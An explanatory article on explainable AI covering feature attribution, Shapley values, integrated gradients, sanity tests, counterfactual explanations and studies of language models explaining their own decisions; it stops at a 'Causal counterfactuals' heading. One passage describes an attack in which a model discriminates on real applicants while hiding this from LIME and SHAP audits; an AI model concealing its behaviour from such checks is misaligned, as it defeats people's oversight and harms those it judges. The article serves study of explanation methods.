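# Counterfactual explanations, concept attribution and intrinsically interpretable models

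## What it means to explain a model, and how feature attribution does it

A machine-learning model is a function that turns an input, such as a photograph or a loan application, into an output. The output is usually a number, such as a credit score or the probability that the photograph shows a cat. A training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, until the outputs fit a large set of examples. A neural network may have billions of parameters, and an engineer can print every one and still not know why the model rejected a particular loan application. Explainable AI is the field of research that tries to explain why models produce the outputs they do.

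Researchers call a model a "black box" if its workings are secret or too complicated to follow. They also say a method treats a model as a black box if it only feeds the model inputs and records the outputs, even if the model's workings are visible. A local explanation concerns one output for one input, and a global explanation concerns the model's behaviour as a whole. A post-hoc explanation comes from a separate procedure run after the model is trained.

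Most post-hoc explanations in use are feature attributions. A feature is one item of the input (a pixel, a word, a column in a table), and a feature attribution gives each feature a number for its contribution to one output. Another kind, the counterfactual explanation, describes a small change to an input that would have given a different, specified output, such as the income at which a lender would have approved a loan. Concept attribution scores how much each concept influenced an output or a class of outputs. A concept is a property that a person can recognise and name, such as stripes. Designers build an intrinsically interpretable model so that its own computation, or a stated part of it, serves as the explanation.

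An explanation can be wrong in a way that is hard to notice, because a wrong explanation can still be convincing. Faithfulness is how closely an explanation matches what the model computes, and plausibility is how closely it matches what people expect. If an image classifier recognises cows by the grass around them, a heat map that highlights the cow is plausible but unfaithful. A faithful map would highlight the grass and look like a mistake. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of the mathematics behind feature attribution methods, Sarpong and Commey (2026) warn that a common way of grading heat maps, by their overlap with boxes people have drawn around the objects, confuses plausibility with faithfulness.

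### A loan model, and a line fitted near one input

An invented model makes the methods easy to check. A lender scores each applicant as

score = 0.04 × income (in thousands) − 0.8 × missed payments + 0.1 × years in job − 2

and approves the loan if the score is 0 or above. An applicant with an income of 40, one missed payment and two years in the job scores 1.6 − 0.8 + 0.2 − 2 = −1.0, so the lender declines. This model is no black box: anyone can read it, and so anyone can see where a method's numbers come from.

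For models that nobody can read, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, proposed LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations). Their idea was that a simple model may describe a complicated one well enough close to a single input, even if it fails everywhere else. LIME first rewrites the input as a list of components that are either present or absent, such as the words of a text or patches of similar pixels in an image. It then makes several thousand variants by switching components off at random, runs the model on each, and gives each variant a weight that shrinks with its distance D from the original, exp(−D²/σ²). Finally it fits a linear function g to the model f by minimising

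L(f, g, π) + Ω(g)

where L is the squared error between g and f under those proximity weights π, and Ω is a penalty on complexity, in practice a cap on the number of components that g may use. The coefficients of g are the attributions. A simpler function of this kind, which reproduces a model's outputs, goes by the name of surrogate.

In one example from the LIME paper, a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into Christianity and atheism got 94% of held-out posts right. LIME's explanation of one output gave weight to "Posting", "Host" and "Re", words that have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class. The explanation was useful because it was implausible, which exposed a classifier that would fail on text from other sources.

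Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge limits to the method. If the model is highly nonlinear even close to the input, no linear function will be faithful there. The components may also be unable to express what the model responds to. A model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro" responds to a tint across the whole picture, which no pattern of present and absent patches can represent. Someone also has to choose the width σ, which determines how close to the input counts as near.

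### Shapley values

Another family of methods borrows a rule from game theory. In 1953 Lloyd Shapley worked out how to divide a team's winnings among its players according to what each adds. For a model, the features are the players and the output is the winnings. The rule needs a value v(S) for every subset S of the features: the output when only the features in S are known. Since the loan model cannot run on a form with blanks, something has to fill them, and the usual filler is a reference input, standing for a typical case or for "feature absent". Take the lender's average applicant, with an income of 50, 0.5 missed payments and 6 years in the job, who scores 0.2. With d features, the Shapley value of feature i is

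φᵢ = Σ over all S without i of [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The second bracket is the change in the output from adding feature i to the features in S. The fraction in front is the probability that exactly the features in S come before i in a random ordering. So φᵢ is the average change in the output from adding feature i, over all orderings of the features.

Changing one feature at a time turns the average applicant into the declined one. Lowering income from 50 to 40 takes the score from 0.2 to −0.2. Raising missed payments from 0.5 to 1 takes it to −0.6, and cutting years in the job from 6 to 2 takes it to −1.0. Each change lowers the score by 0.4, and would do so in any order because the model only adds up its terms. Each feature therefore has a Shapley value of −0.4, and the three sum to −1.2, the gap between the two scores. LIME's linear model, fitted to the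 same replacements with no penalty on complexity, has these same three values as its coefficients.

Order matters when the output isn't a plain sum. We can attribute the decision instead of the score by counting approval as 1 and refusal as 0. The average applicant is barely above the approval threshold, so whichever feature changes first changes the decision to refusal, and the later ones add nothing. Each of the three features comes first in two of the six orders, so each receives −1/3. These attributions differ from those for the score, but both sets are correct for the same applicant and model.

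In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced SHAP, the popular form of this approach. They observed that LIME and several other methods produce explanations of the same form, a constant plus one number per feature, and proved that only the Shapley values satisfy all three of the following conditions. The numbers must add up to the model's output (local accuracy). A feature that is missing from the input must get zero (missingness). If the model changes so that a feature's contribution grows or stays the same whatever the other inputs are, its attribution must not fall (consistency). LIME's usual weights violate at least one of these conditions, so Lundberg and Lee derived the weights that make a LIME-style regression return Shapley values.

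The theorem takes v as given, so it doesn't settle which v to use. Exact values are also hard to compute because they require the output for all 2^d subsets, which Sarpong and Commey consider infeasible beyond about 20 features. Software samples subsets instead, except for ensembles of decision trees, where the TreeSHAP algorithm computes exact values in reasonable time.

### Gradients and integrated gradients

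Neural networks allow a method that needs less computation, because the software that trains them already computes gradients. The gradient of the output with respect to a feature is the rate at which the output changes when that feature changes slightly. For the loan model, the gradients are the weights 0.04, −0.8 and 0.1, the same for every applicant. They depend on the units used (the first would be 0.00004 if income were in pounds), so on their own they are a poor measure of contribution.

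A worse trouble is that a gradient can be zero for a feature that matters. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example of a function that rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and stays flat from there on. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, yet x is the entire reason that the output is 1. Their remedy, integrated gradients, adds up the gradients along the straight line from a reference input x′ to the input x:

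IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

As α runs from 0 to 1, the input moves from the reference to the case being explained, and the integral includes the slope at every point along the way. In the example, the slope is 1 over half the distance from 0 to 2, which gives the correct attribution of 1. The attributions always sum to F(x) − F(x′), a property called completeness. In practice, 20 to 300 gradient computations approximate the integral. For the loan model, the slope is constant, so the method multiplies each weight by the applicant's distance from the reference and again gives −0.4 for each feature.

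The two methods agree on linear models but can disagree on nonlinear ones. For the function min(x₁, x₂), with reference (0, 0) and input (1, 3), integrated gradients assigns all the credit to x₁, which is the smaller of the two along the straight path between them, while Shapley values split the credit evenly. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one result to the other is "somewhat subjective". They claimed that integrated gradients is the only method of its type with certain desirable properties, but Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, note that others have since found counterexamples. They offer several alternative sets of axioms that only integrated gradients satisfies, though this doesn't explain why a user should want those axioms.

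### The reference input

The larger dependence is on the reference. Here is the declined applicant again, against three different ones.

| Reference input (income, missed payments, years in job) | Its score | Income | Missed payments | Years in job | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average applicant (50, 0.5, 6) | 0.2 | −0.4 | −0.4 | −0.4 | −1.2 |
| An applicant just over the line (45, 0, 3) | 0.1 | −0.2 | −0.8 | −0.1 | −1.1 |
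| All zeros (0, 0, 0) | −2.0 | +1.6 | −0.8 | +0.2 | +1.0 |

If the reference is the average applicant, the three features contribute equally to the refusal. If it is someone who barely qualified for a loan, the missed payment is the main reason. If it is a row of zeros, the default in many implementations, the applicant's modest income counts strongly in their favour. All three attributions are correct for the same model, but they use different references, so an attribution can't be interpreted without knowing its reference.

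An attribution of −0.4 for income covers the whole gap of ten thousand between this applicant's income and the average, so it does not mean that the score would change by 0.4 if income changed by one unit. Nor does it describe how income affects a borrower's ability to repay, which is a causal question about the world that querying the model cannot settle.

Mixing an input with a reference can also produce applicants who could not exist. The average applicant already has half a missed payment, and the mixtures can be stranger. If the model also took in age, then filling in the average six years in the job for a nineteen-year-old would describe someone who started work at thirteen. The loan formula still gives a sensible score for such a case, but a neural network has to extrapolate, with no training data to constrain its output. LIME and Shapley values both average over many such outputs.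 Sarpong and Commey describe an attack by Slack and colleagues in which a model discriminates when scoring real applicants but not when scoring the artificial mixtures, so its LIME and SHAP explanations don't reveal the discrimination.

An alternative to mixing in reference values is to define v(S) as the average output over real people who share the known features. This conditional version keeps inputs realistic, but it can give credit to a feature the model never uses. Suppose the lender's records include age, which the loan model ignores but which perfectly tracks years in the job. Knowing the applicant's age then reveals the years in the job, so the conditional Shapley values split that −0.4 into −0.2 for each. Sarpong and Commey report a divided literature, in which Janzing and colleagues favour replacement because the conditional version confuses association with causation, and Aas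 and colleagues favour conditioning for risk management because replacement evaluates the model on cases that never occur. Replacement seems the better choice for finding out what a model computes, although it means testing the model on impossible applicants.

### Deletion tests

Researchers don't know the correct attributions for a real neural network, so they check attributions indirectly. The most natural check is to delete the features that an attribution ranks highest and measure how much the output changes. This works perfectly on the loan model, where setting income back to 50 raises the score from −1.0 to −0.6, the 0.4 change implied by the attribution. For images, researchers blank out or scramble the top-ranked pixels step by step and plot the drop in output.

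Deleting pixels leaves a photograph full of grey holes, unlike anything in the training data, and Sundararajan and colleagues objected that the score might drop for that reason alone. They found no empirical test that could separate artefacts of the altered data from faults in the model or the attribution method, so they turned to axioms. The tester also has to pick a replacement value for the deleted pixels, and an attribution method that uses the same value as its reference presumably has an advantage.

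Hooker and colleagues, whose work Sarpong and Commey summarise, answered the first objection with a test called ROAR, for "remove and retrain". It deletes the top-ranked features throughout the data, trains a new model on what is left, and compares the loss of accuracy with the loss from deleting features at random. Blanked inputs are normal for the new model because it was trained on them. Hooker and colleagues also showed that strange inputs alone could account for the whole drop in accuracy that ordinary deletion tests had credited to good attributions. But ROAR needs a full training run for every point on the curve, and it tests the retrained models instead of the original one. If two features carry the same information, a retrained model can use the second when the first is deleted, which makes the first look unimportant.

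Deletion-style measures do not agree well with each other either. According to Sarpong and Commey, Tomsett and colleagues found that a method that ranks at the top under one measure often ranks at the bottom under another.

### Randomisation tests

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) set a much weaker requirement in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. A saliency map is a feature attribution for an image, drawn as a heat map over its pixels. If the map explains what a model has learned, then destroying that learning should change the map. In one test, they replaced a trained network's parameters with random values, starting from the output layer and working down, and compared the maps before and after. In the other, they shuffled the labels of the training images, trained a new network until it had memorised the shuffled labels (over 95% accuracy on the training set, but chance accuracy on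 new images), and compared its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels.

Plain gradients passed, as did Grad-CAM, which uses gradients at the last convolutional layer to produce a coarse map of the important regions. Guided backpropagation, which computes a gradient but discards negative values on the way back through the network, failed because its maps hardly changed however much of the network was random. Guided Grad-CAM, which combines guided backpropagation with Grad-CAM, also failed. Both failed methods were widely used, and their maps looked good. Adebayo and colleagues showed that an edge detector, a classical image filter that involves no training or model, produces strikingly similar pictures. Most viewers will accept a map that traces the outline of a bird as a sound explanation of the label "bird", whatever the network was doing.

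Integrated gradients gave mixed results. After randomisation, its maps still showed the bird, and their rank correlation with the original maps stayed high when signs were ignored. When signs were included, the correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised. The method multiplies the gradient by the input's difference from the reference, so the input's outline stays visible whatever the gradient is. Sarpong and Commey's table lists integrated gradients as passing both tests without qualification, which oversimplifies the original findings.

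*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, a 2021 reply, reported that the test's outcome depends on the data. On images with more than one object, where only one of them decides the label, guided backpropagation passed too. The outcome also depends on how one measures similarity between two maps. *Playing the network backward* (2026) drops the common structural similarity index (SSIM), citing a finding by Binder and colleagues that similarity scores can stay deceptively high because some of the input's structure survives randomisation from the top. In *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026), however, SSIM was the only measure that showed any change in one method's maps, falling to roughly 0.5 while a rank correlation stayed at about 1.00. *qZACH-ViT* (2026), on a classifier for medical images, reports a map whose cosine similarity to its randomised version was 0.963, apparently a clear failure,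 although the top tenth of image patches overlapped by only 0.109, about what chance would give.

So researchers still use the tests but give them less weight. The tests can rule out a map as an explanation of the model if it does not change under any measure, but a change shows only that the map depends on the parameters in some way, which does not establish that the map is faithful.

### Where feature attribution stands in 2026

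Sarpong and Commey's survey, from July 2026, pulls these dependencies together. An attribution, in their account, rests on up to five choices that users seldom see:

- what it means for a feature to be absent (the function v);
- the reference input;
- the path from the reference to the input, for methods that integrate;
- the distribution of altered inputs, for methods such as LIME;
- the conservation rule, for methods that pass the output back through a network layer by layer while holding its total fixed.

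Sarpong and Commey use this to explain a finding by Krishna and colleagues, who compared six attribution methods on four tasks and found a median rank correlation below 0.5 between explanations of the same output. In their view, two methods that differ in these choices compute different quantities, so disagreement between the methods comes from the choices and is not evidence about the model.

This is correct but limited, and the loan table supports it. It is less reassuring for someone who has to act on an explanation, because nothing in the mathematics stops a lender from picking whichever reference gives the most convenient reasons. Theorems also show that there are things attributions cannot reveal, whatever choices one makes.

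Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item disclosure checklist. They illustrate it with a one-paragraph report on a credit-risk model with 14 features. The report specifies the output (probability of default), the 1,000 reference cases and the version of v, and gives one result from a randomisation test and one measure of faithfulness. It also notes that income and debt-to-income ratio have a correlation of 0.71, and that the attributions therefore understate their joint effect.

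## Counterfactual explanations: definition and computation

A counterfactual explanation can show the declined applicant what income would have been enough, which an attribution of −0.4 for income cannot. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) proposed the form that most later work uses in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box*. In their example, which is also about a loan, the lender refused an applicant with an income of £30,000 but would have agreed at £45,000. They define a counterfactual explanation as a set of new values for some of the input variables, together with the output that the model would have returned for them if all other variables were unchanged.

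Counterfactual explanations draw on an idea from philosophy. David Lewis and others judged statements of the form "if p had been the case, q would have been too" by considering the closest possible world in which p holds. For a model, the closest possible world is the one with the smallest change to the input that produces a different output. A counterfactual can explain a model's output even if the model is wrong. Wachter and colleagues imagine somebody who believes a person is honest because that person is a Capricorn. A different star sign would have changed the belief, and this explains the belief even though star signs have nothing to do with honesty.

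### The objective

To compute a counterfactual, Wachter and colleagues look for the changed input x′ that solves

min over x′, max over λ: λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here x is the original input, f is the trained model, y′ is the desired output and d measures the distance between two inputs. The squared term penalises missing the desired output, and the positive number λ sets its weight. Since λ can grow without limit, maximising over it makes the penalty for any miss infinite, so the best x′ is the nearest input that produces exactly the desired output. In practice the software solves for x′ with a modest λ, raises λ, and repeats until the output is close enough. Unlike training, this search keeps the model's parameters fixed and adjusts the input, but the same optimisers work for both.

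Distance needs a common scale, because a year in a job and a thousand pounds of income aren't directly comparable. Wachter and colleagues suggest dividing the change in each feature by that feature's typical spread:

d(x, x′) = Σₖ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

MADₖ, the median absolute deviation of feature k, is the median of each person's distance from the feature's median value. A few extreme values affect it less than they affect the standard deviation. But it is zero if more than half of the people share one value, as could easily happen with missed payments, and someone then has to choose a scale by hand.

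Suppose the spreads in the loan data are 10 for income (in thousands), 1 for missed payments and 5 for years in the job. The declined applicant, with an income of 40, one missed payment and two years in the job, needs another 1.0 on the score. One unit of distance adds 0.4 to the score through higher income (10 × 0.04), 0.8 through fewer missed payments and 0.5 through more years in the job (5 × 0.1). The nearest counterfactual therefore removes the missed payment, which adds 0.8, and includes two more years in the job, which add the remaining 0.2. The answer can change if some features must stay fixed.

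| Features free to change | Nearest approved applicant (income, missed payments, years in job) | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 40, 0, 4 | 1.4 |
| Income and years in job | 40, 1, 12 | 2.0 |
| Income only | 65, 1, 2 | 2.5 |

The same case shows why λ has to rise. At λ = 10, the search stops at three years in the job instead of four, because going further would increase the distance more than it would reduce the penalty. The score there is −0.1, so the lender would still refuse. At λ = 100, the search reaches 3.9 years and a score of −0.01.

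### How the distance changes the answer

Minimizing the sum of absolute changes tends to leave most features unchanged. Squaring the changes first tends to spread them across many features, because several small changes then add up to less than one large one. With squared distances, the nearest approved applicant has an income of 43.8, 0.24 missed payments and 4.4 years in the job. Every feature has changed, and the number of missed payments is impossible because it isn't a whole number.

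Wachter and colleagues had the same problem with a small neural network that predicts law students' first-year grades. Its inputs are a student's earlier grade-point average (GPA), score on the law school entrance exam (LSAT) and race, coded 0 for white and 1 for black. They asked what would have to change for the network to predict an average grade. These are the answers for one black student with a below-average prediction.

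| Distance | GPA | LSAT | Race |
|---|---|---|---|
| (original values) | 3.3 | 28.0 | 1 |
| Squared, unscaled | 3.5 | 28.1 | −0.3 |
| Squared, unscaled, race restricted to 0 or 1 | 5.3 | 28.9 | 0 |
| Squared, scaled by standard deviation, race restricted | 3.4 | 33.4 | 0 |
| Absolute, scaled by MAD, race restricted | 3.3 | 33.5 | 0 |

GPA has a much smaller range than LSAT scores, so without scaling the search tends to change GPA, and it produces a GPA of 5.3 on a scale that normally stops at 4. The last row is the easiest to put into words. If the student had an LSAT score of 33.5 and were white, the network would predict an average grade. This is also evidence that the network's output for this student depends on race. However, a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged doesn't show that the network ignores race, since the final counterfactuals for white students leave it unchanged even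 though the same network uses it.

This kind of search can also get stuck in a local minimum, an x′ that no small step improves even though a better one exists. Wachter and colleagues therefore start from several random points and keep the best result. The other results can serve as alternative explanations.

### What makes a counterfactual good

A nearby input with a different output may still be a poor explanation. Researchers have come to judge counterfactuals by several properties:

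- validity: the model does give the changed input the desired output;
- proximity: the change is small under the chosen distance;
- sparsity: the change involves few features;
- realism: the changed input resembles cases that occur in the data;
- diversity: when there are several counterfactuals, they differ from one another;
- actionability: the person concerned could make the change.

Many papers call realism "plausibility", which invites confusion with the plausibility of an explanation that matches what people expect.

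A counterfactual explanation can rarely have all of these properties at once. In the loan example, the nearest counterfactual changes two features and is at a distance of 1.4, while the nearest that changes only one feature is at a distance of 2.0. The two-feature counterfactual also isn't actionable, because nobody can go back and make a missed payment on time. Offering the applicant all three rows of the loan table gives a diverse set but raises the average distance from 1.4 to about 2.0.

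Choosing the closest counterfactual also makes its validity fragile. All three counterfactuals score exactly 0, so even a slightly stricter model would reject them. If retraining moves the model's constant from −2 to −2.2, an applicant with no missed payments and four years in the job is rejected again. *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI* (Artelt, Olsen and Tierney, 2026) describes a robust version of the problem, in which the changed input must get the desired output from every model in a set of likely variants. To be approved with a constant of −2.2 as well, the applicant would need six years in the job, at a distance of 1.8 from the original input.

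For images, proximity and realism conflict sharply. The nearest image with a different label usually differs from the original by changes too faint for anyone to see. Security researchers call such images adversarial examples and find them by solving much the same optimisation problem. They are valid counterfactuals and very close to the original, but a person learns nothing from them. Wachter and colleagues concluded that whether a counterfactual describes a possible world matters at least as much as how close it is to the original, and they did not think counterfactuals were ready to explain image classifiers.

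### Gradient search and diverse sets

Like the original method, most methods for neural networks improve x′ step by step using the gradient of the objective. They are fast, but they can't guarantee that the counterfactual they find is the nearest one, and failing to find one doesn't prove that none exists. Artelt and colleagues report that evolutionary search is common for decision trees, which have no useful gradient, and for categorical features such as marital status. The software keeps a population of candidate inputs, alters them at random and retains the best.

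DiCE (Diverse Counterfactual Explanations; Mothilal, Sharma and Tan, 2020) searches for several counterfactuals at once. As Mohammadi, Karimi and colleagues explain in *Scaling Guarantees for Nearest Counterfactual Explanations* (2020), DiCE's objective contains an extra term, the determinant of a matrix of the similarities between every pair of counterfactuals. For two counterfactuals with similarity s, on a scale from 0 to 1, the determinant is 1 − s². It is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they have nothing in common, so rewarding a large determinant favours counterfactuals that differ from one another.

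### Guaranteed nearest answers

In *Model-Agnostic Counterfactual Explanations for Consequential Decisions*, Karimi, Barthe and colleagues (2020) obtained a guarantee by using tools that engineers use to prove software correct. Their method, MACE, turns the model into a logical formula that is true of an input exactly when the model gives it the other output. For each unit in a ReLU network, a common type of neural network, the formula requires that either z ≥ 0 and the unit outputs z, or z < 0 and it outputs 0, where z is the unit's value before ReLU is applied. Further formulas limit the distance from the original input to at most δ and rule out changes such as a fall in age. A program called a satisfiability solver then either finds an input that satisfies all the formulas or proves that none exists.

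MACE scales distances to run from 0 to 1 and first uses a solver to search for a counterfactual within distance δ = 0.5 of the input. If the solver finds one, MACE tries 0.25 next; if the solver proves that there is none, MACE tries 0.75. Ten rounds of halving locate the smallest distance to within 0.001, and the solver proves that no counterfactual lies below the lower bound. This works for any model and distance that a simple computer program can express, including random forests.

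Twenty ReLU units already allow about a million combinations of active and inactive units, and Mohammadi and colleagues note that the solver may never finish on a network of that size. They switched to mixed-integer programming, a form of optimisation in which some variables must be whole numbers. Each ReLU unit gets a variable that is 1 when the unit is active and 0 when it isn't, and linear inequalities relate this variable to the unit's input and output.

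The gain comes from bounds on z. If z cannot go below zero for any input within the current distance, the unit is always active and the optimiser has one fewer choice to explore. One version of the method therefore starts with a tiny distance, where the bounds are tight, and doubles it until it finds a counterfactual. It then narrows the distance by binary search, as MACE does.

Mixed-integer programming found closer counterfactuals than DiCE, and in less time, on networks with two layers of ten units. On one of the three datasets, DiCE found no counterfactual for 2 of the 500 people tested. But DiCE scaled better to larger networks, where numerical errors in the mixed-integer optimiser sometimes broke the guarantee that was the reason for using it. To produce diverse sets, Mohammadi and colleagues require each new counterfactual to lie at least a fixed distance from all earlier ones. With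 six counterfactuals per person, their sets were about as diverse as DiCE's and much closer to the original input.

### Realistic counterfactuals

These exact methods impose only modest rules on the answer. They keep whole numbers whole, choose one category per categorical feature and can keep values within the observed range. They would still allow the nineteen-year-old with six years in the job, because each value is normal on its own.

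FACE (Feasible and Actionable Counterfactual Explanations), which Poyiadzi and colleagues proposed in 2020, keeps counterfactuals realistic by using only real cases. It links similar data points in a network, gives links through sparse regions a higher weight, and finds the path with the lowest total weight from the original input to a point with the desired output. For the declined applicant, every later point on the path, including the last, would be an actual past applicant. However, the closest suitable person may still be very different from the applicant, and the explanation discloses somebody's record.

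Other methods learn what realistic inputs look like, for example with an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses an input into a short code and reconstructs the input from that code. After training on real cases, it reconstructs unusual inputs less accurately than inputs similar to those cases, so a search can penalize reconstruction error in its objective. The search can also alter the code instead of the input and decode the result.

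For images, several methods use diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise. These methods add noise to the original photograph and then remove it in steps, using the classifier's gradient to steer each step towards the desired label. The denoising keeps the result looking like a photograph, so the change of label tends to come from something visible, such as the shape of a beak. But the result also depends on the generator's training data. If a certain beak nearly always appeared with a certain plumage in that data, the generator may change both when the classifier responds to only one, and a viewer can't tell which from the picture alone.

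### How hard the search is

Most methods lack guarantees for a mathematical reason. Artelt and colleagues collected the known results on how computing time grows with the size of the problem. A problem is tractable if some algorithm solves it in polynomial time, meaning the time grows no faster than a fixed power of the size. Nobody has found such an algorithm for any NP-hard problem, and most computer scientists believe none exists, a conjecture written P ≠ NP.

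| Model | Finding the nearest counterfactual |
|---|---|
| Single perceptron (a weighted sum and a threshold, like the loan model) | Polynomial |
| Monotonic classifier (raising a feature can push the output only one way) | Polynomial |
| Decision tree, or free binary decision diagram (a similar flowchart whose branches may rejoin) | Polynomial |
| k-nearest neighbours (copies the label of the most similar training cases) | Hard, except with continuous inputs and Euclidean distance |
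| ReLU network | Hard |
| Ensemble of trees or of perceptrons | Hard |

Counterfactuals are easy to compute for some models. For the loan model, it was enough to rank the features by how much each unit of distance adds to the score and change the highest-ranked feature first. In a decision tree, every leaf (end point) corresponds to a list of conditions, so an algorithm can find the smallest change that reaches each leaf with the desired output, then choose the smallest of these changes. In an ensemble, the trees vote, so the output depends on the combination of leaves, and a hundred trees with ten leaves each have up to 10¹⁰⁰ combinations.

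Artelt and colleagues prove that finding an approximately optimal counterfactual is also hard. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a result within a factor of 2^p(n) of the best value of Wachter and colleagues' objective, where n is the size of the model and p is any polynomial. This holds for ReLU networks with one hidden layer, ensembles of trees and k-nearest neighbours, all with yes/no inputs. The proofs encode 3-SAT, a standard NP-hard problem, so an algorithm with even this loose guarantee would also solve 3-SAT. Since the objective includes a penalty for missing the desired output, a very bad result may be an input that doesn't change the decision at all.

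These theorems concern the worst case, and counterfactuals may be much easier to compute for ordinary models, as Mohammadi and colleagues' running times suggest. For continuous inputs such as income, the question of approximation is largely open. Additional requirements can make the problem hard even for tractable models. For example, finding the nearest realistic counterfactual is hard for a single perceptron if a ReLU network is used to define what counts as realistic. Artelt and colleagues recommend settling for a reasonable counterfactual instead of the best one in most applications, and they point out that some types of model are unsuitable when a decision requires the exact answer. That advice is sensible, but a lender who picks one reasonable counterfactual from many has the same freedom as one who picks a convenient reference input.

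### Language models asked about their own decisions

Asking a large language model what would have changed its answer seems to avoid the need for a search. Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, tested seven models on this. The models had to predict from age and education whether a person earned more than $50,000, from four features whether a house cost more than $1.5 million, and from four others whether a patient had heart disease. Each dataset contained every possible combination of the feature values, between 1,600 and 1,936 rows, so the researchers could check the models' replies exactly.

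Each model first classified every row, which gave the researchers its complete decision boundary and the true nearest counterfactual for any row. They then asked the model to revise each row so that its answer would change. An edit was valid if the model had given the revised row the other answer when classifying it on its own. The researchers measured minimality by excess distance, which is the distance from the original row to the edit minus the distance from the original row to its true nearest counterfactual. Distance is the average change across the features, each as a fraction of its range, so an excess of 1 would span the whole dataset. In a second condition, the researchers asked for the smallest change that would alter the answer and explained how to compute the distance. The results below are averages over the seven models.

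| Dataset | Valid, any edit | Excess distance | Valid, smallest edit | Excess distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 97% | 0.13 | 36% | 0.02 |
| House prices | 96% | 0.36 | 20% | 0.03 |
| Heart disease | 98% | 0.36 | 27% | 0.02 |

When the prompt didn't ask for small edits, the models nearly always changed the answer, but their edits were much too large. To turn a cheaper house into one worth over $1.5 million, OpenAI's o3 chose the largest house in the dataset, with five bedrooms and 10,000 square feet, in 46% of cases. Such a large edit doesn't show how small a change would have been enough. When the prompt asked for the smallest edit, most edits were too small to cross the boundary. The excess distances in the last column are low partly because they cover only valid edits, and a small edit is valid mainly when the original was already close to the boundary. The models found the exact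 nearest counterfactual 3% of the time without the request and 15% with it.

Mayne and colleagues found that an unstable boundary does not explain the failures. When they reworded the income question in 50 ways for Llama 3.3 70B, 91% of its invalid edits stayed invalid under every wording. Poor arithmetic can't fully explain the failures either, since the reasoning models picked the closest of four houses at least 98% of the time. The best clue came from 30 reasoning traces of a DeepSeek model, in which it treated the boundary as belonging to some other system and never tried to predict its own answer. Prompting it to do so raised validity only from 21% to 23%.

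The seven models date from 2024 and 2025, so the exact rates may not hold for newer ones. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on the effect of model size, although its ten open-weight models, from the LLaMA-3 and Qwen-2.5 families, are no newer. The models labelled film reviews as positive or negative and judged whether one sentence followed from another, then tried to change their own answers by making minimal edits to the text. On film reviews, LLaMA's success rate rose from 3% with 1 billion parameters to 82% with 70 billion, and Qwen's from 17% with 1.5 billion to 94% with 72 billion. Across all conditions, the success rate was about 12 percentage points higher with each doubling in model size.

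Mayne and colleagues saw no clear relation between a model's general ability and its success, but their smallest model had 27 billion parameters, and models of that size already did well in the later study. The tasks also differ. Replacing "dull" with "engaging" changes few words but probably takes a review well past the boundary. Kalyvas and colleagues measured how much of the text stayed the same, and usually most of it did. They could not measure the overshoot because nobody can list every possible review.

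Kalyvas and colleagues also tried a prompt that made the model name the words behind its answer before editing them. In 15 of 20 comparisons, this prompt gave the highest share of edits within passages that people had marked as evidence, which is a gain in plausibility. They report that it lowered faithfulness, measured by how often the answer changed, but their figures are more mixed. Compared with the plain prompt, it raised that rate in 11 cases and lowered it in nine, including all six for the three largest Qwen models.

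Anyone who gets a counterfactual from a language model can check its validity by submitting the edited input in a fresh conversation. Checking minimality is harder because it requires searching through other possible inputs.

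## What a counterfactual explanation tells the person affected

Suppose the lender tells the declined applicant, "If your income had been £65,000, we would have approved your loan." This only describes what the model would have returned that day with the rest of the form unchanged. The applicant will probably take it as a promise that earning £65,000 will get them the loan, but whether it will depends on facts about the applicant's life and the lender's plans that the model does not contain. Counterfactual explanations resemble adversarial examples, causal counterfactuals and recourse, but they differ from all three.

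### Adversarial examples

Adversarial examples can be valid counterfactuals, as the faintly altered images showed, so validity alone cannot distinguish the two. One proposed difference is that people can see the change in a counterfactual explanation. Another is realism. Kuhl, Artelt and Hammer (2022), in *Keep Your Friends Close and Your Counterfactuals Closer*, note that restricting the search to realistic inputs avoids counterfactuals that look like adversarial examples. Freiesleben (2022), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, uses the true label to distinguish them, since the model must be wrong about an adversarial example but may be right or wrong about a counterfactual.

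Suppose a lender's model also uses job titles, and it approves an applicant who changes "cleaner" to "hygiene technician" on the form. The change is visible and the new form is realistic, so the form isn't adversarial by either of those tests. Under Freiesleben's test, the new form is an adversarial example if the applicant would not repay, because the approval is then an error. If the applicant would repay, the refusal was the error. His test is the most precise of the three, but a lender can't apply it on the day of the decision. Purpose doesn't distinguish adversarial examples from counterfactual explanations either, because an applicant could use the edit to deceive the lender and a journalist could use the same edit to expose the model's flaw.

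The categories therefore overlap. The new job title is a good explanation of the model but terrible advice from the lender's point of view. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019) treats this sort of gaming as one case of a general problem, which is that people can change a feature in many ways and the lender has only some of them in mind.

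### Causal counterfactuals

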